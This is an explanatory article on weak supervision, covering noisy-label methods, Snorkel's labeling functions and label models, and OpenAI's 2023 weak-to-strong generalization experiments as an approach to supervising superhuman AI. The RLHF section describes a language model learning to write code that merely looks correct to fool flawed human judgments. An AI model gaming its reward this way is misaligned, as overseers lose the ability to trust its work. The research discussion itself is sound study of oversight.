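# Weak supervision in machine learning and its use in AI alignment

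## Learning from unreliable labels: the problem and the early methods

Weak supervision is the branch of machine learning that trains models on labels known to be unreliable. The labels may come from hand-written rules, databases built for other purposes, casual paid workers or other models. The field developed because careful labeling is expensive. It has also been part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, since 2023, when OpenAI researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. This is relevant because humans will sometimes misjudge the work of a system more capable than themselves, and the system will train on those judgments.

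Most of the vocabulary comes from supervised learning, where a training example has two parts: a description of some object (such as the text of a film review) and a label giving the answer ("positive"). For each example, the model outputs a probability for every possible label, and a loss function turns that output into a penalty. The usual penalty for classification, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label. It is close to zero when p is 0.99 and large when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty, but doesn't check whether the labels are correct. Correct labels are called ground truth. Researchers try to keep some of them aside to score the finished model, even when they trained it on worse labels.

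Modern models learn from these labels only after pretraining, in which a network learns from large amounts of unlabeled data. A language model, for instance, learns to predict words in ordinary text. Fine-tuning then trains the same network further on a smaller labeled set for one task. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) already described this two-phase recipe as the common pattern of successful deep learning. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about film reviews before it is trained on any labeled ones.

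Labels cost money because someone has to read the text, look at the image or take the measurement. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) tested an idea about ambiguous words on 37,232 hand-tagged examples, which had taken three years to tag. Medical labels require doctors, and many languages have hardly any labeled text. Large language models increasingly provide a cheap substitute by annotating data for smaller models.

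### Two meanings of the term

In its broad sense, "weak supervision" means any training on labels that fall short of full ground truth. *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhou, 2018) divides it into three kinds. Supervision is incomplete when only some examples have labels, inexact when the labels are too coarse, such as an image labeled "dog" without the dog's location, and inaccurate when some labels are wrong, perhaps because the annotator was tired or the image was unclear. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) still uses this division. Some reference works use the term more narrowly, as another name for semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones and so covers mainly the incomplete kind.

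In the narrow use, which the Snorkel system of 2017 helped to spread, weak supervision means labels written as programs.

The kinds of weak supervision often occur together, as Zhou notes, but inaccurate supervision is the most relevant to alignment. A person who has to judge work beyond their competence can nearly always give a verdict, but it may be wrong, and nobody at hand can tell when it is.

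### The early methods

Distant supervision takes its labels from a database of known facts. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, wanted a program that extracts relations from text, such as which country contains which city. The hand-labeled collections of the time held about 17,000 examples. The public database Freebase listed millions of such facts but had no sentences marked as expressing them. The researchers assumed that if Freebase lists a relation between two entities, any sentence that mentions both might express it. They matched 1.8 million facts against Wikipedia, using 800,000 articles for training, so nobody had to label sentences by hand.

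The Freebase entry for Virginia and Richmond matches the phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia", a wording that later helps with Vienna and Austria. But many of the matches are bad. The entry for France and Nantes matches a sentence on how Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France, which has nothing to do with where Nantes is. To reduce the effect of bad matches, the classifier combines the wording and grammar of every sentence that mentions a given pair, so a stray sentence counts for little beside a phrase that recurs across thousands of pairs. The finished system extracted 10,000 facts at a precision of 67.6%. Combining sentences doesn't help when the same kind of mismatch recurs. Many people die in the town where they were born, and the matching counts sentences about their deaths as evidence about their birthplaces.

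In crowdsourcing, a buyer pays many inexpensive workers to label examples, usually with several workers per example. Some are careless, some answer at random, and a few give wrong answers on purpose, but the buyer does not know in advance which workers are unreliable. Majority voting is the obvious remedy, and Zhou reports that it performs well in practice, but it gives a guesser's answer as much weight as an expert's. Long before crowdsourcing, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed an alternative in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for patient records in which the true answer is not available. Their method estimates each observer's error rate from the pattern of answers alone.

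That looks circular. With the true answers in hand, anyone could count each worker's errors; with the error rates in hand, anyone could work out the likely answers. The algorithm simply goes round the circle until the numbers settle. It starts from a rough guess at the answers, typically the majority vote, and tallies how often each worker departs from it. Then it recomputes the answers, giving each candidate answer c a probability proportional to

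p(c) × e₁(c) × e₂(c) × …

where p(c) is the share of examples whose true label is c, and each e(c) is the estimated rate at which that worker gives the reply they gave when the truth is c. With the new answers it tallies the errors again.

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and the current estimates make Ann right 90% of the time and Ben and Carl 60%. Ann calls a review positive and the other two call it negative. "Positive" scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and "negative" scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 (the equal shares cancel), so the method gives "positive" a probability of 80% and overrules the majority. Multiplying is valid only if the workers err independently of one another given the true label. If Ben, Carl and a dozen others all follow the same mistaken rule, the method raises its estimates of their accuracy because they agree, and lowers its estimate of Ann's.

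In self-training, a model labels its own data with little outside help. These labels are called pseudolabels, which are labels that a rule or a model generates and that training treats as correct. Yarowsky's program sorted 7,538 occurrences of the word "plant" into living things and factories, starting from two seed words. The 82 examples with "life" were labeled "living", the 106 with "manufacturing" were labeled "factory", and the other 7,350 had no label. A classifier trained on the 188 labeled examples found more clues, such as "animal" for the living sense and "equipment" or "employee" for the factory sense. The program applied these clues to the unlabeled examples, kept the labels it was most confident of, retrained on the larger set and repeated the process. It could also correct some mistakes, because a word rarely changes its sense within one document. Accuracy in Yarowsky's tests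 exceeded 96%. By the end, broader clues like "plant growth" ranked above the seed words, and the classifier could label thousands of sentences that contained neither seed word.

Lee's version for neural networks takes the most probable class for each unlabeled image, trains on it as if it were true, and recomputes it at every update. The weight on these pseudolabels starts at zero and rises slowly, so that poor early guesses do little damage. On a standard set of handwritten digits with 600 true labels, the method cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. The obvious risk is that further training reinforces confident wrong guesses.

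Lee also showed that the procedure is in effect a form of entropy minimization, which Grandvalet and Bengio had proposed in 2004 in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the classes, measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes and natural logarithms, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 prediction has 0.33, and a certain prediction has zero. The method adds the average entropy on unlabeled examples, times a weight λ, to the loss, so confident predictions lower the loss regardless of which class they favor.

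A reward for confidence carries no information about which answer is right, but it favors class boundaries that run through gaps in the data. A boundary through a dense cluster leaves many examples near 50/50, and the easiest way to lower their entropy is to move the boundary into a gap. This helps if the gaps separate the classes. In Grandvalet and Bengio's simulations with two clusters that matched the classes, the error rate averaged 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for a model that ignored the unlabeled data and 10.4% for one that had every label. When they drew the true boundary through the middle of each cluster instead, tuning pushed λ close to zero, and the unlabeled data did not help.

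Noise-robust losses keep the labels unchanged but adjust how much each one counts in training. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) applies this approach to marking names in text. Performance is measured by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses names or marks false ones. On one standard dataset, a large language model scored 66.2, a small model fine-tuned on its labels scored 65.5, and fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82.0. The small model had learned the large model's errors along with its correct labels. To reduce this, the method drops a word from the loss when the small model's prediction differs from the label and its confidence is below a threshold, which is fitted from the training data without any ground truth.

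Distrusting all kinds of disagreement equally lowered the average score on a biomedical collection from 69.6 to 64.4. Applying the rule only where the label was "no name here" raised it from 69.6 to 70.7, because the language model's most common mistake there was missing names. The best variants gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points on average per collection, which is useful but small compared with the gaps of about 9 to 17 points between noisy and correct labels.

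### Random and systematic error

All these methods depend on the errors being scattered, so that bad labels stand out from a pattern in the other sentences, the other workers' labels or the model's own confident predictions. Random errors usually meet this condition. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes them to ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgment and randomness in a language model's output. Systematic errors depend on the example and recur on similar ones, as when a language model consistently misclassifies a certain topic, so a model trained on the labels can learn them.

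If 200 of 1,000 similar positive reviews are mislabeled "negative" at random, nothing in the text predicts which ones. Short of memorizing individual reviews, a model minimizes its average penalty, at 0.50, by giving every review an 80% chance of being positive. Since 80% is more than half, it answers "positive" every time and gets all 1,000 right, even though only 800 of the training labels were correct.

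Now suppose the 200 mislabeled reviews are exactly those that contain the phrase "not bad", because the labeling rule looks for the word "bad". The labels are still 80% accurate. But a model flexible enough to pick up the phrase can reduce its penalty to almost nothing by answering "negative" wherever "not bad" occurs, while the model that gets every review right by answering as before still has a penalty of 0.50. Training therefore pushes the flexible model toward the error. It ends up with 800 reviews right, no better than its labels, and will misread "not bad" in every new review that contains it. A cruder model that could not represent the phrase would not have learned this error.

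The early methods give little protection here. Five rules that all search for "bad" agree with one another, so Dawid and Skene's method estimates that they are accurate. A flexible model learns to predict the wrong labels, so a loss that gives less weight to labels the model disagrees with does not filter them out. Rewarding confident predictions then makes the model more confident in its mistakes.

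The accuracy of a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates this for statistical research by simulating annotators of health records. One annotator flips 15% of its labels at random, so it is 85% accurate. Another is 93.8% accurate but misses 3% of the positive cases among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones. The random annotator makes a real treatment effect look smaller than it is. The more accurate one would make a treatment with no effect appear to raise the number of positive cases by more than a third, if those misses were its only errors.

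Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the effects of random and consistent label errors on model training, using the same data for both. They fine-tuned a model that picks an answer from a list, such as which department should handle a ticket, on 2,818 examples and reached 86.9% accuracy. Replacing 20% of the labels with a random wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when the replacement was instead one fixed wrong option for each correct answer, chosen because the model already tended to confuse the two. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may widen the gap. However, their consistent errors were mild because they depended only on the correct answer and not on the wording of the message, so nothing in a ticket indicated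 that its label was wrong.

When rules write the labels, the errors are tied to wording. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on news topics. With 70% of the labels randomly wrong, accuracy fell by only about 10%. It fell by up to 35% on Hausa news, where rules had supplied the labels and about half were wrong. One rule, for example, used a list of African countries and capitals to pick out the topic "Africa". The Hausa set also had only some 2,000 training examples, against 108,000 in the English one, so the comparison is not clean. But the researchers also compared the model's loss on right and wrong labels. Under random noise, wrong labels still had a visibly higher loss when training stopped. Under the rules' errors, the two were much harder to tell apart, and BERT fitted both at similar rates,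 so its pretraining had not kept it from learning the mistakes. Four noise-handling methods, two of which had received the true noise rates in advance, improved accuracy on the rule-labeled sets by less than 1.5%.

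## Snorkel: labels written as programs

Rules make systematic errors, but one rule can label a million examples, and its author can rewrite it in minutes. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed writing many rules that may overlap and contradict one another, and using the contradictions to estimate each rule's accuracy. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a software system. The user writes the rules as short programs, a statistical model merges their outputs into one label per example, and an ordinary classifier trains on the merged labels.

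### Labeling functions

Each program, called a labeling function, takes an example and either returns a label, which may be wrong, or abstains. One of Snorkel's test tasks was to find sentences in medical abstracts that present a chemical as the cause of a disease. Each pair of a chemical and a disease in the same sentence is one example. A typical labeling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease does, and abstains if the word isn't there.

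Two more functions look the pair up in a database of chemical effects. One returns "true" if the database lists the pair under "Causes", and the other returns "false" if it lists the pair under "Treats". Distant supervision is thus one of several sources of labels, which can also include crowd workers and existing classifiers. The researchers wrote 33 functions for this task and ran them on 8,272 pairs.

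### The label model

The second step merges the functions' outputs, or votes, without any ground truth. The statistical model that does this is the label model. In its simplest form, each function i has two unknown numbers. Its coverage βᵢ is the probability that it labels an example at all, and its accuracy αᵢ is the probability that a label it gives is correct. The model assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that the functions err independently of one another given the true label. If the true label is y, the probability of a particular set of votes is then a product with one factor per function:

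- βᵢαᵢ if function i votes for y
- βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if it votes against y
- 1 − βᵢ if it abstains

Nobody knows y, so the model averages over both possibilities:

P(votes) = ½ P(votes | yes) + ½ P(votes | no)

Fitting the model means choosing the accuracies and coverages that maximize the sum of log P(votes) over all the unlabeled examples, which requires no correct labels. The 2016 algorithm searches for the maximum by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting these values in many small steps. If the labeling functions are independent, this is essentially Dawid and Skene's problem of unreliable observers, except that a few programs each label a large part of the data.

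A user can estimate sources' accuracies from how often they agree. For example, three independent sources that never abstain might have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The user doesn't know these numbers but can count how often each pair agrees. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first agrees with the second on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of examples, and with the third equally often. The second and third agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

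Now write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. The product of two votes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so its average is 0.32 for each pair that includes the first source and 0.16 for the other pair. Let a be twice a source's accuracy minus one, which puts a coin flip at 0 and a perfect source at 1. Because the sources err independently, the average product for any pair equals the product of their two a's:

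a₁a₂ = 0.32, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.16

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a₁², so a₁ = √(0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16) = 0.8. The first source's accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The same steps give an accuracy of 0.7 for each of the other two sources.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this shortcut, which is not part of the 2016 algorithm. It built the shortcut into a label model named FlyingSquid, which recovered the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods. The square root does not determine the sign, since sources with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The method must therefore assume that the sources are, on the whole, better than chance.

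Once it has the accuracies, the label model can overrule a majority, as Dawid and Skene's method can. Suppose the first source votes "yes" and the other two vote "no". "Yes" scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 and "no" scores 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049, so the label model gives "yes" a probability of about 62%. One more "no" from a source with an accuracy of 0.7 would make "no" the more likely label.

### The end model

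The third step trains a classifier, the end model, on these probabilities. Its noise-aware loss is the usual penalty averaged over the possible labels, each weighted by its probability. For the example above, that is −0.62 log p − 0.38 log(1 − p), where p is the end model's probability for "yes". On its own, this example would push p toward 0.62, while an example labeled 99% "yes" would push it toward 0.99.

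An end model is necessary because labeling functions leave some examples unlabeled. One of the medical abstracts contained the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." All 33 functions abstained on whether magnesium caused this muscle disease. A neural network trained on Snorkel's labels correctly marked the causal link as true. It had learned from the wording of whole sentences, not only from the phrases that the functions look for.

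Ratner and colleagues also proved in 2016 that, with a fixed set of labeling functions, the end model's error falls with more unlabeled examples at the same rate as it would with more hand-labeled ones. The proof assumes that the votes fit the label model and that, once the votes are known, the text gives no further information about the true label. A rule that labels "not bad" as negative breaks the second assumption, because the phrase indicates which of the "negative" reviews are really positive. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the systematic errors that rules typically make.

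### Correlated sources

Labeling functions are rarely independent, since one person often writes several versions of the same idea. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten functions. Five always vote alike and are right half the time. The other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. The best fit of a model that assumes all ten are independent assigns 100% accuracy to the five identical functions and 50% to the five good ones.

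The model treats the copies as perfect because five independent sources would agree on every example only if all of them were perfect. Measured against the copies, the good functions appear to be right only half the time, so the merged labels are no more accurate than the coin. A plain majority vote with ties broken at random would get about 74% right, because the good functions force a tie on most of the examples where the coin is wrong.

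The 2016 version let users declare such dependencies, for instance that one function nearly duplicates another or corrects its mistakes. Users of early versions struggled with this, so the 2017 system searches the votes for correlated pairs and adds a term to the model for each. In one test, the researchers pooled 125 functions that different people had written for the same task, many of them redundant. With correlations included, the label model reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's functions. However, this method depends on having other sources that make different errors.

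### Snorkel's results

The researchers tested Snorkel on four tasks that extract relations from text. They compared it with distant supervision on every task except the one using clinical notes, where no suitable database existed, so they used hand-built text patterns instead. All figures are F1 scores.

| Task | Earlier method | Label model alone | End model | End model on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
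| Chemical reactions in research abstracts | 17.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 | not available |
| Pain levels in clinical notes | 72.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | not available |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 29.4 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 15.4 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

On the two tasks that had hand labels for comparison, Snorkel came within two points of the hand-labeled result on one and matched it on the other. Its 132% average improvement over earlier methods is less informative because it comes mostly from the two tasks where the earlier method scored below 20. The gain on clinical notes was about 13%. The end model doesn't always improve on the label model, and on the married couples task it scored three points lower.

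To measure what the label model contributes, the researchers also trained end models on the plain average of the votes. Across these four tasks and two others, estimating the sources' accuracies improved the end model's score by an average of 5.81% in relative terms, or about three points. The gain ranged from 0.5 points on clinical notes to 5.5 on chemical reactions. Their analysis suggests that weighting helps most when examples receive a moderate number of votes. If most examples receive a single vote, there is nothing to weigh, and if they receive dozens of votes from sources that are mostly right, the majority is nearly always correct. The average example in the four text tasks received only 1.2 to 1.8 votes, which may explain why the gain wasn't larger.

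Snorkel also claimed that writing rules is a better use of an expert's time than labeling. Fifteen researchers attended a two-day workshop, where the first day's seven hours of instruction included two and a half hours for writing functions to find married couples. Models trained on their functions had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of crowd workers' labels, about 2,500 each. Only one pair in twelve was a married couple, so each hand-labeled set contained about 200 positive examples, which is little for a network that had to learn the task largely from these labels. The text models were LSTMs, a type of network common before today's pretrained language models, and pretraining has since made small labeled sets much more useful.

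### Majority votes and clean labels

Later studies have tested both parts of the claim, that a label model beats majority voting and that rules beat a modest number of correct labels. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which Ratner co-wrote, collected 22 datasets with labeling functions and compared more than 120 combinations of methods. No combination was consistently best. On 11 of the 14 classification datasets, the best combination included a label model that estimates the labeling functions' accuracies, while on only one did it include plain majority voting.

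The 11 wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were spread over four different label models, and choosing the best of 83 combinations by test score favors the approach with more entries. The winner led majority voting by 0.05 points on news topics and by 10 on married couples. Averaged over the classification datasets, the two best ways to merge votes were majority voting and MeTaL, a successor to Snorkel's label model. A label model can also do much worse than majority voting. When the researchers adapted FlyingSquid to mark names in text, its merged labels had an average F1 of 38.6, against 64.4 for majority voting.

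*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method performed best on a newer set of tasks. On one task, classifying unfair clauses in online contracts, end models that also trained on 200 correct labels reached an F1 of 58.2 with majority voting, 57.2 with Dawid and Skene, 55.7 with Snorkel and 35.2 with FlyingSquid. Estimating accuracies therefore helps on some datasets but not others, and it is still hard to predict which ones.

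*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) put the second claim to a harsher test by examining methods for training end models on rule-made labels. Published results for these methods had relied on correct labels, often thousands of them, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without any correct labels, none of the methods did noticeably better than the rules themselves. One reason is that a well-pretrained model at first does better than its labels but learns their errors as training continues, so it matters when training stops.

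A user who already has correct labels can train on them directly. On most of the classification tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 10 to 20 correct examples per class matched or beat COSINE, one of the strongest methods, which used the same examples only for tuning. Fine-tuning on the rules' labels and then on the correct ones was the simplest way to use both, and it worked best. It worked much better when the correct labels often contradicted the rules, presumably because those examples showed the model where the rules fail. But with 50 correct examples per class, adding the rules' labels gained less than 1% on six of eight datasets.

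Zhang and colleagues replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the older datasets had few classes and often carelessly written rules. They measured how many correct labels a model needs before it can do without the rules. The number was under 200 on four of six older datasets but over 1,000 on two new ones, one with 77 types of bank customers' questions and the other with 31 types of product reviews. Better rules also raised the number. When the researchers rewrote the rules for a task on chemicals and proteins with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience, the rules' precision rose from 55% to 63% and the number of correct labels needed rose from about 800 to 1,600.

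The findings of the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels over 77 classes is only about 13 per class, close to the figure from 2023. The papers' comparisons also differ, since the 2025 study let the rule-trained model learn from the correct labels too. Rules are worth writing when there are many classes or when labeling requires an expert, but some correct labels are still necessary. The researchers used 250 correct labels just to write the rules for product reviews.

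### Language models as rule writers and as sources

Writing good rules takes time, and language models can now do part of the work. In *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, Guan, Chen and Koudas (2023) showed GPT-3.5 fifty examples per dataset and asked for a label and the keywords or patterns that point to it. Each keyword became a labeling function unless it was less than 60% accurate on validation data or nearly duplicated another. The functions could then label the remaining thousands of examples without further calls to the model. On Yelp reviews, the end model reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.7% using experts' rules. On relations between chemicals and proteins, it reached only 27.3%, compared with 54.3% using experts' rules. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, so that gap may well have closed.

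More recent systems keep a person involved. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which users fill in a form instead of writing code. The system picks out examples on which the functions disagree or the classifier is least confident, and a language model analyzes them and suggests corrected labels or new functions. It achieved similar or higher accuracy in much less time than Snorkel, direct labeling by GPT-3.5 and a manual labeling tool. A language model can also serve as the labeling function, with each prompt treated as a separate source. Different prompts to the same model are likely to produce some of the same mistakes, and *DALL* cites a method that estimates these dependencies from how similar the prompts are.

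Researchers have also used label models to check the answers of AI systems. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. They scored every answer with 33 imperfect checkers, which were other language models acting as judges or trained to rate answers. Their system, Weaver, turns each score into a vote of "correct" or "incorrect", discards the least reliable checkers, estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often pairs of them agree, and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

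Weaver chose the right answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 72.2% for taking the most common one. A perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. Most of Weaver's gain comes from using checkers at all, but weighting them also helps, beating a plain average of their scores by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset. Weaver still uses correct labels for 1% of the questions, typically five to ten, to estimate how common correct answers are. A small network trained on the merged labels, the equivalent of an end model, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

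Like the simplest model of 2016, Weaver has the weakness of assuming that its sources err independently. Its gains shrank as the number of checkers grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases that the checkers share on hard questions.

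## OpenAI's 2023 experiment: a weak model supervises a strong one

A person who doubts one of Snorkel's labels can usually check it by reading the example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied how to train a model when nobody can do that. Its example is an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so their judgments would be unreliable labels.

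The usual way to align a language model relies on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the second is 1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)), which is about 88% when the second scores two points higher. Further training then teaches the language model to write responses that score highly. If people regularly prefer code that merely looks correct, the reward model learns this systematic error, and the language model learns to write code that looks correct whether or not it is.

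Burns and colleagues call the general problem weak-to-strong learning. To study it without superhuman models, they replaced the human with a small language model and the superhuman system with a larger one trained on the small model's labels. They had some reason to be optimistic, because a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code follows the instructions. The labels would then only have to get the model to use what it already knows, which is called elicitation, and a few mistakes might not matter much. When a strong model trained this way performs better than the model that labeled its data, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

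### Three training runs and a score

For each task, the researchers trained three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on ground truth. Its predictions on examples it hasn't seen become the weak labels.
- The strong student is a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on those weak labels.
- The strong ceiling is the same larger model, fine-tuned on ground truth.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

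PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. The measure becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If they score 88% and 90%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

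The experiment used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers describe the weakest supervisors as roughly at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

### Results

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task. The researchers turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. On these, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students.

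In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move, PGR could exceed 40% if the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student. With the smallest supervisors it was close to zero, and larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones. Some students with very weak supervisors even did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had made its existing ability harder to use.

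The third task was to train reward models on the human comparisons that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This task was the closest to alignment work. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without additional methods.

The basic effect is easy to reproduce. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure. On four others, all three models were almost perfect.

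### Keeping the student from copying errors

On reward modeling, students much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one epoch, a single pass through the training data. They were learning the supervisor's systematic errors, and memorization can't explain the decline because they had not seen any example twice. Models trained on labels generated by rules follow a similar course. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires ground-truth labels.

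The researchers' most successful remedy was an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees. For a yes-or-no question x, this confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The student's own answer, f̂(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Using both terms is equivalent to training on the blended label (1 − α) f_w(x) + α f̂(x).

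Suppose the supervisor gives a film review a 30% chance of being positive, while the student gives it 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student toward 30%. The blended label instead counts the student's answer as 1 and gives it a weight of α. If α is 0.75, the label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its answer. The weak labels count most early on, because α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

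With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a benefit with its own, much smaller models. The loss helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. The method also relies on knowing how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", and this approach is practical only when there are few possible answers.

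For chess, OpenAI tried bootstrapping, which goes from the weak supervisor to the strong student in several small steps instead of one large one. The weak supervisor labeled puzzles to train a somewhat larger model, which labeled new puzzles to train a second, which did the same for the final student. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of leveling off. The method gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

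A different step improved reward models. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations, without data on which responses people had preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR, although some of those responses came from people or stronger models and may have given the student extra help.

Later work has focused on the data as well as the loss. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that simply discarding wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and make the student perform poorly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematics problems.

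### What came from weak supervision, and what changed

Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning and cite Snorkel, but their experiment doesn't use Snorkel's labeling functions or label model. Most of their methods come from semi-supervised learning, including the use of a teacher's pseudolabels and the confidence loss, which is closely related to self-training and entropy minimization. Bootstrapping was already a familiar proposal in alignment research.

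The OpenAI researchers also tried standard remedies for noisy labels, with little success. A loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels did no better than cross-entropy. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

| | Snorkel | The 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Many rules, databases and other sources | One model |
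| What "weak" describes | The labels | The labels and the supervisor's ability |
| Why labels are wrong | Rules are crude shortcuts | The supervisor can't do better |
| More capable party | The people who write the rules | The student |
| Purpose of training | To teach a classifier a task | To elicit what the student already knows |
| Ground truth | Expensive | Available in the experiment, but perhaps unobtainable for superhuman work |

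The number of label sources matters most for the method. Snorkel's rules can conflict with one another, but a single supervisor's labels can conflict only with the student's predictions. The confidence loss gives those predictions some weight in training, but the researchers chose that weight, α, themselves.

In the experiment, the researchers used correct labels to train the supervisor, compute the performance gap recovered (PGR) and compare methods. They consulted these labels many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside for later tests. People supervising a superhuman system might not have correct labels, which would leave them with no performance ceiling to compare it with and no reliable test set. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that weak-to-strong generalization is hard to verify when humans don't know the ground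 truth. EleutherAI argues that the method isn't a complete solution because someone would still need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Two disanalogies

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. The first is imitation saliency. A model trained on human writing is probably good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, so it could learn to give the answer a human would give instead of its own best answer. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable experience of small models' mistakes.

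The results suggest that the student's performance depends heavily on how easily it can learn the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied these errors less often than smaller ones, although a more flexible model should be able to fit them better. Perhaps a small model's errors are hard for a large one to learn from limited data. In one test, the researchers made the errors easy to learn by building a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor's labels. When the labels contained the same number of random errors instead, the student did much better than its labels.

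In a more extreme test, every question included a sentence giving the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The large gains on language tasks therefore depended on the supervisor's errors being difficult to copy, which may not be true of human errors.

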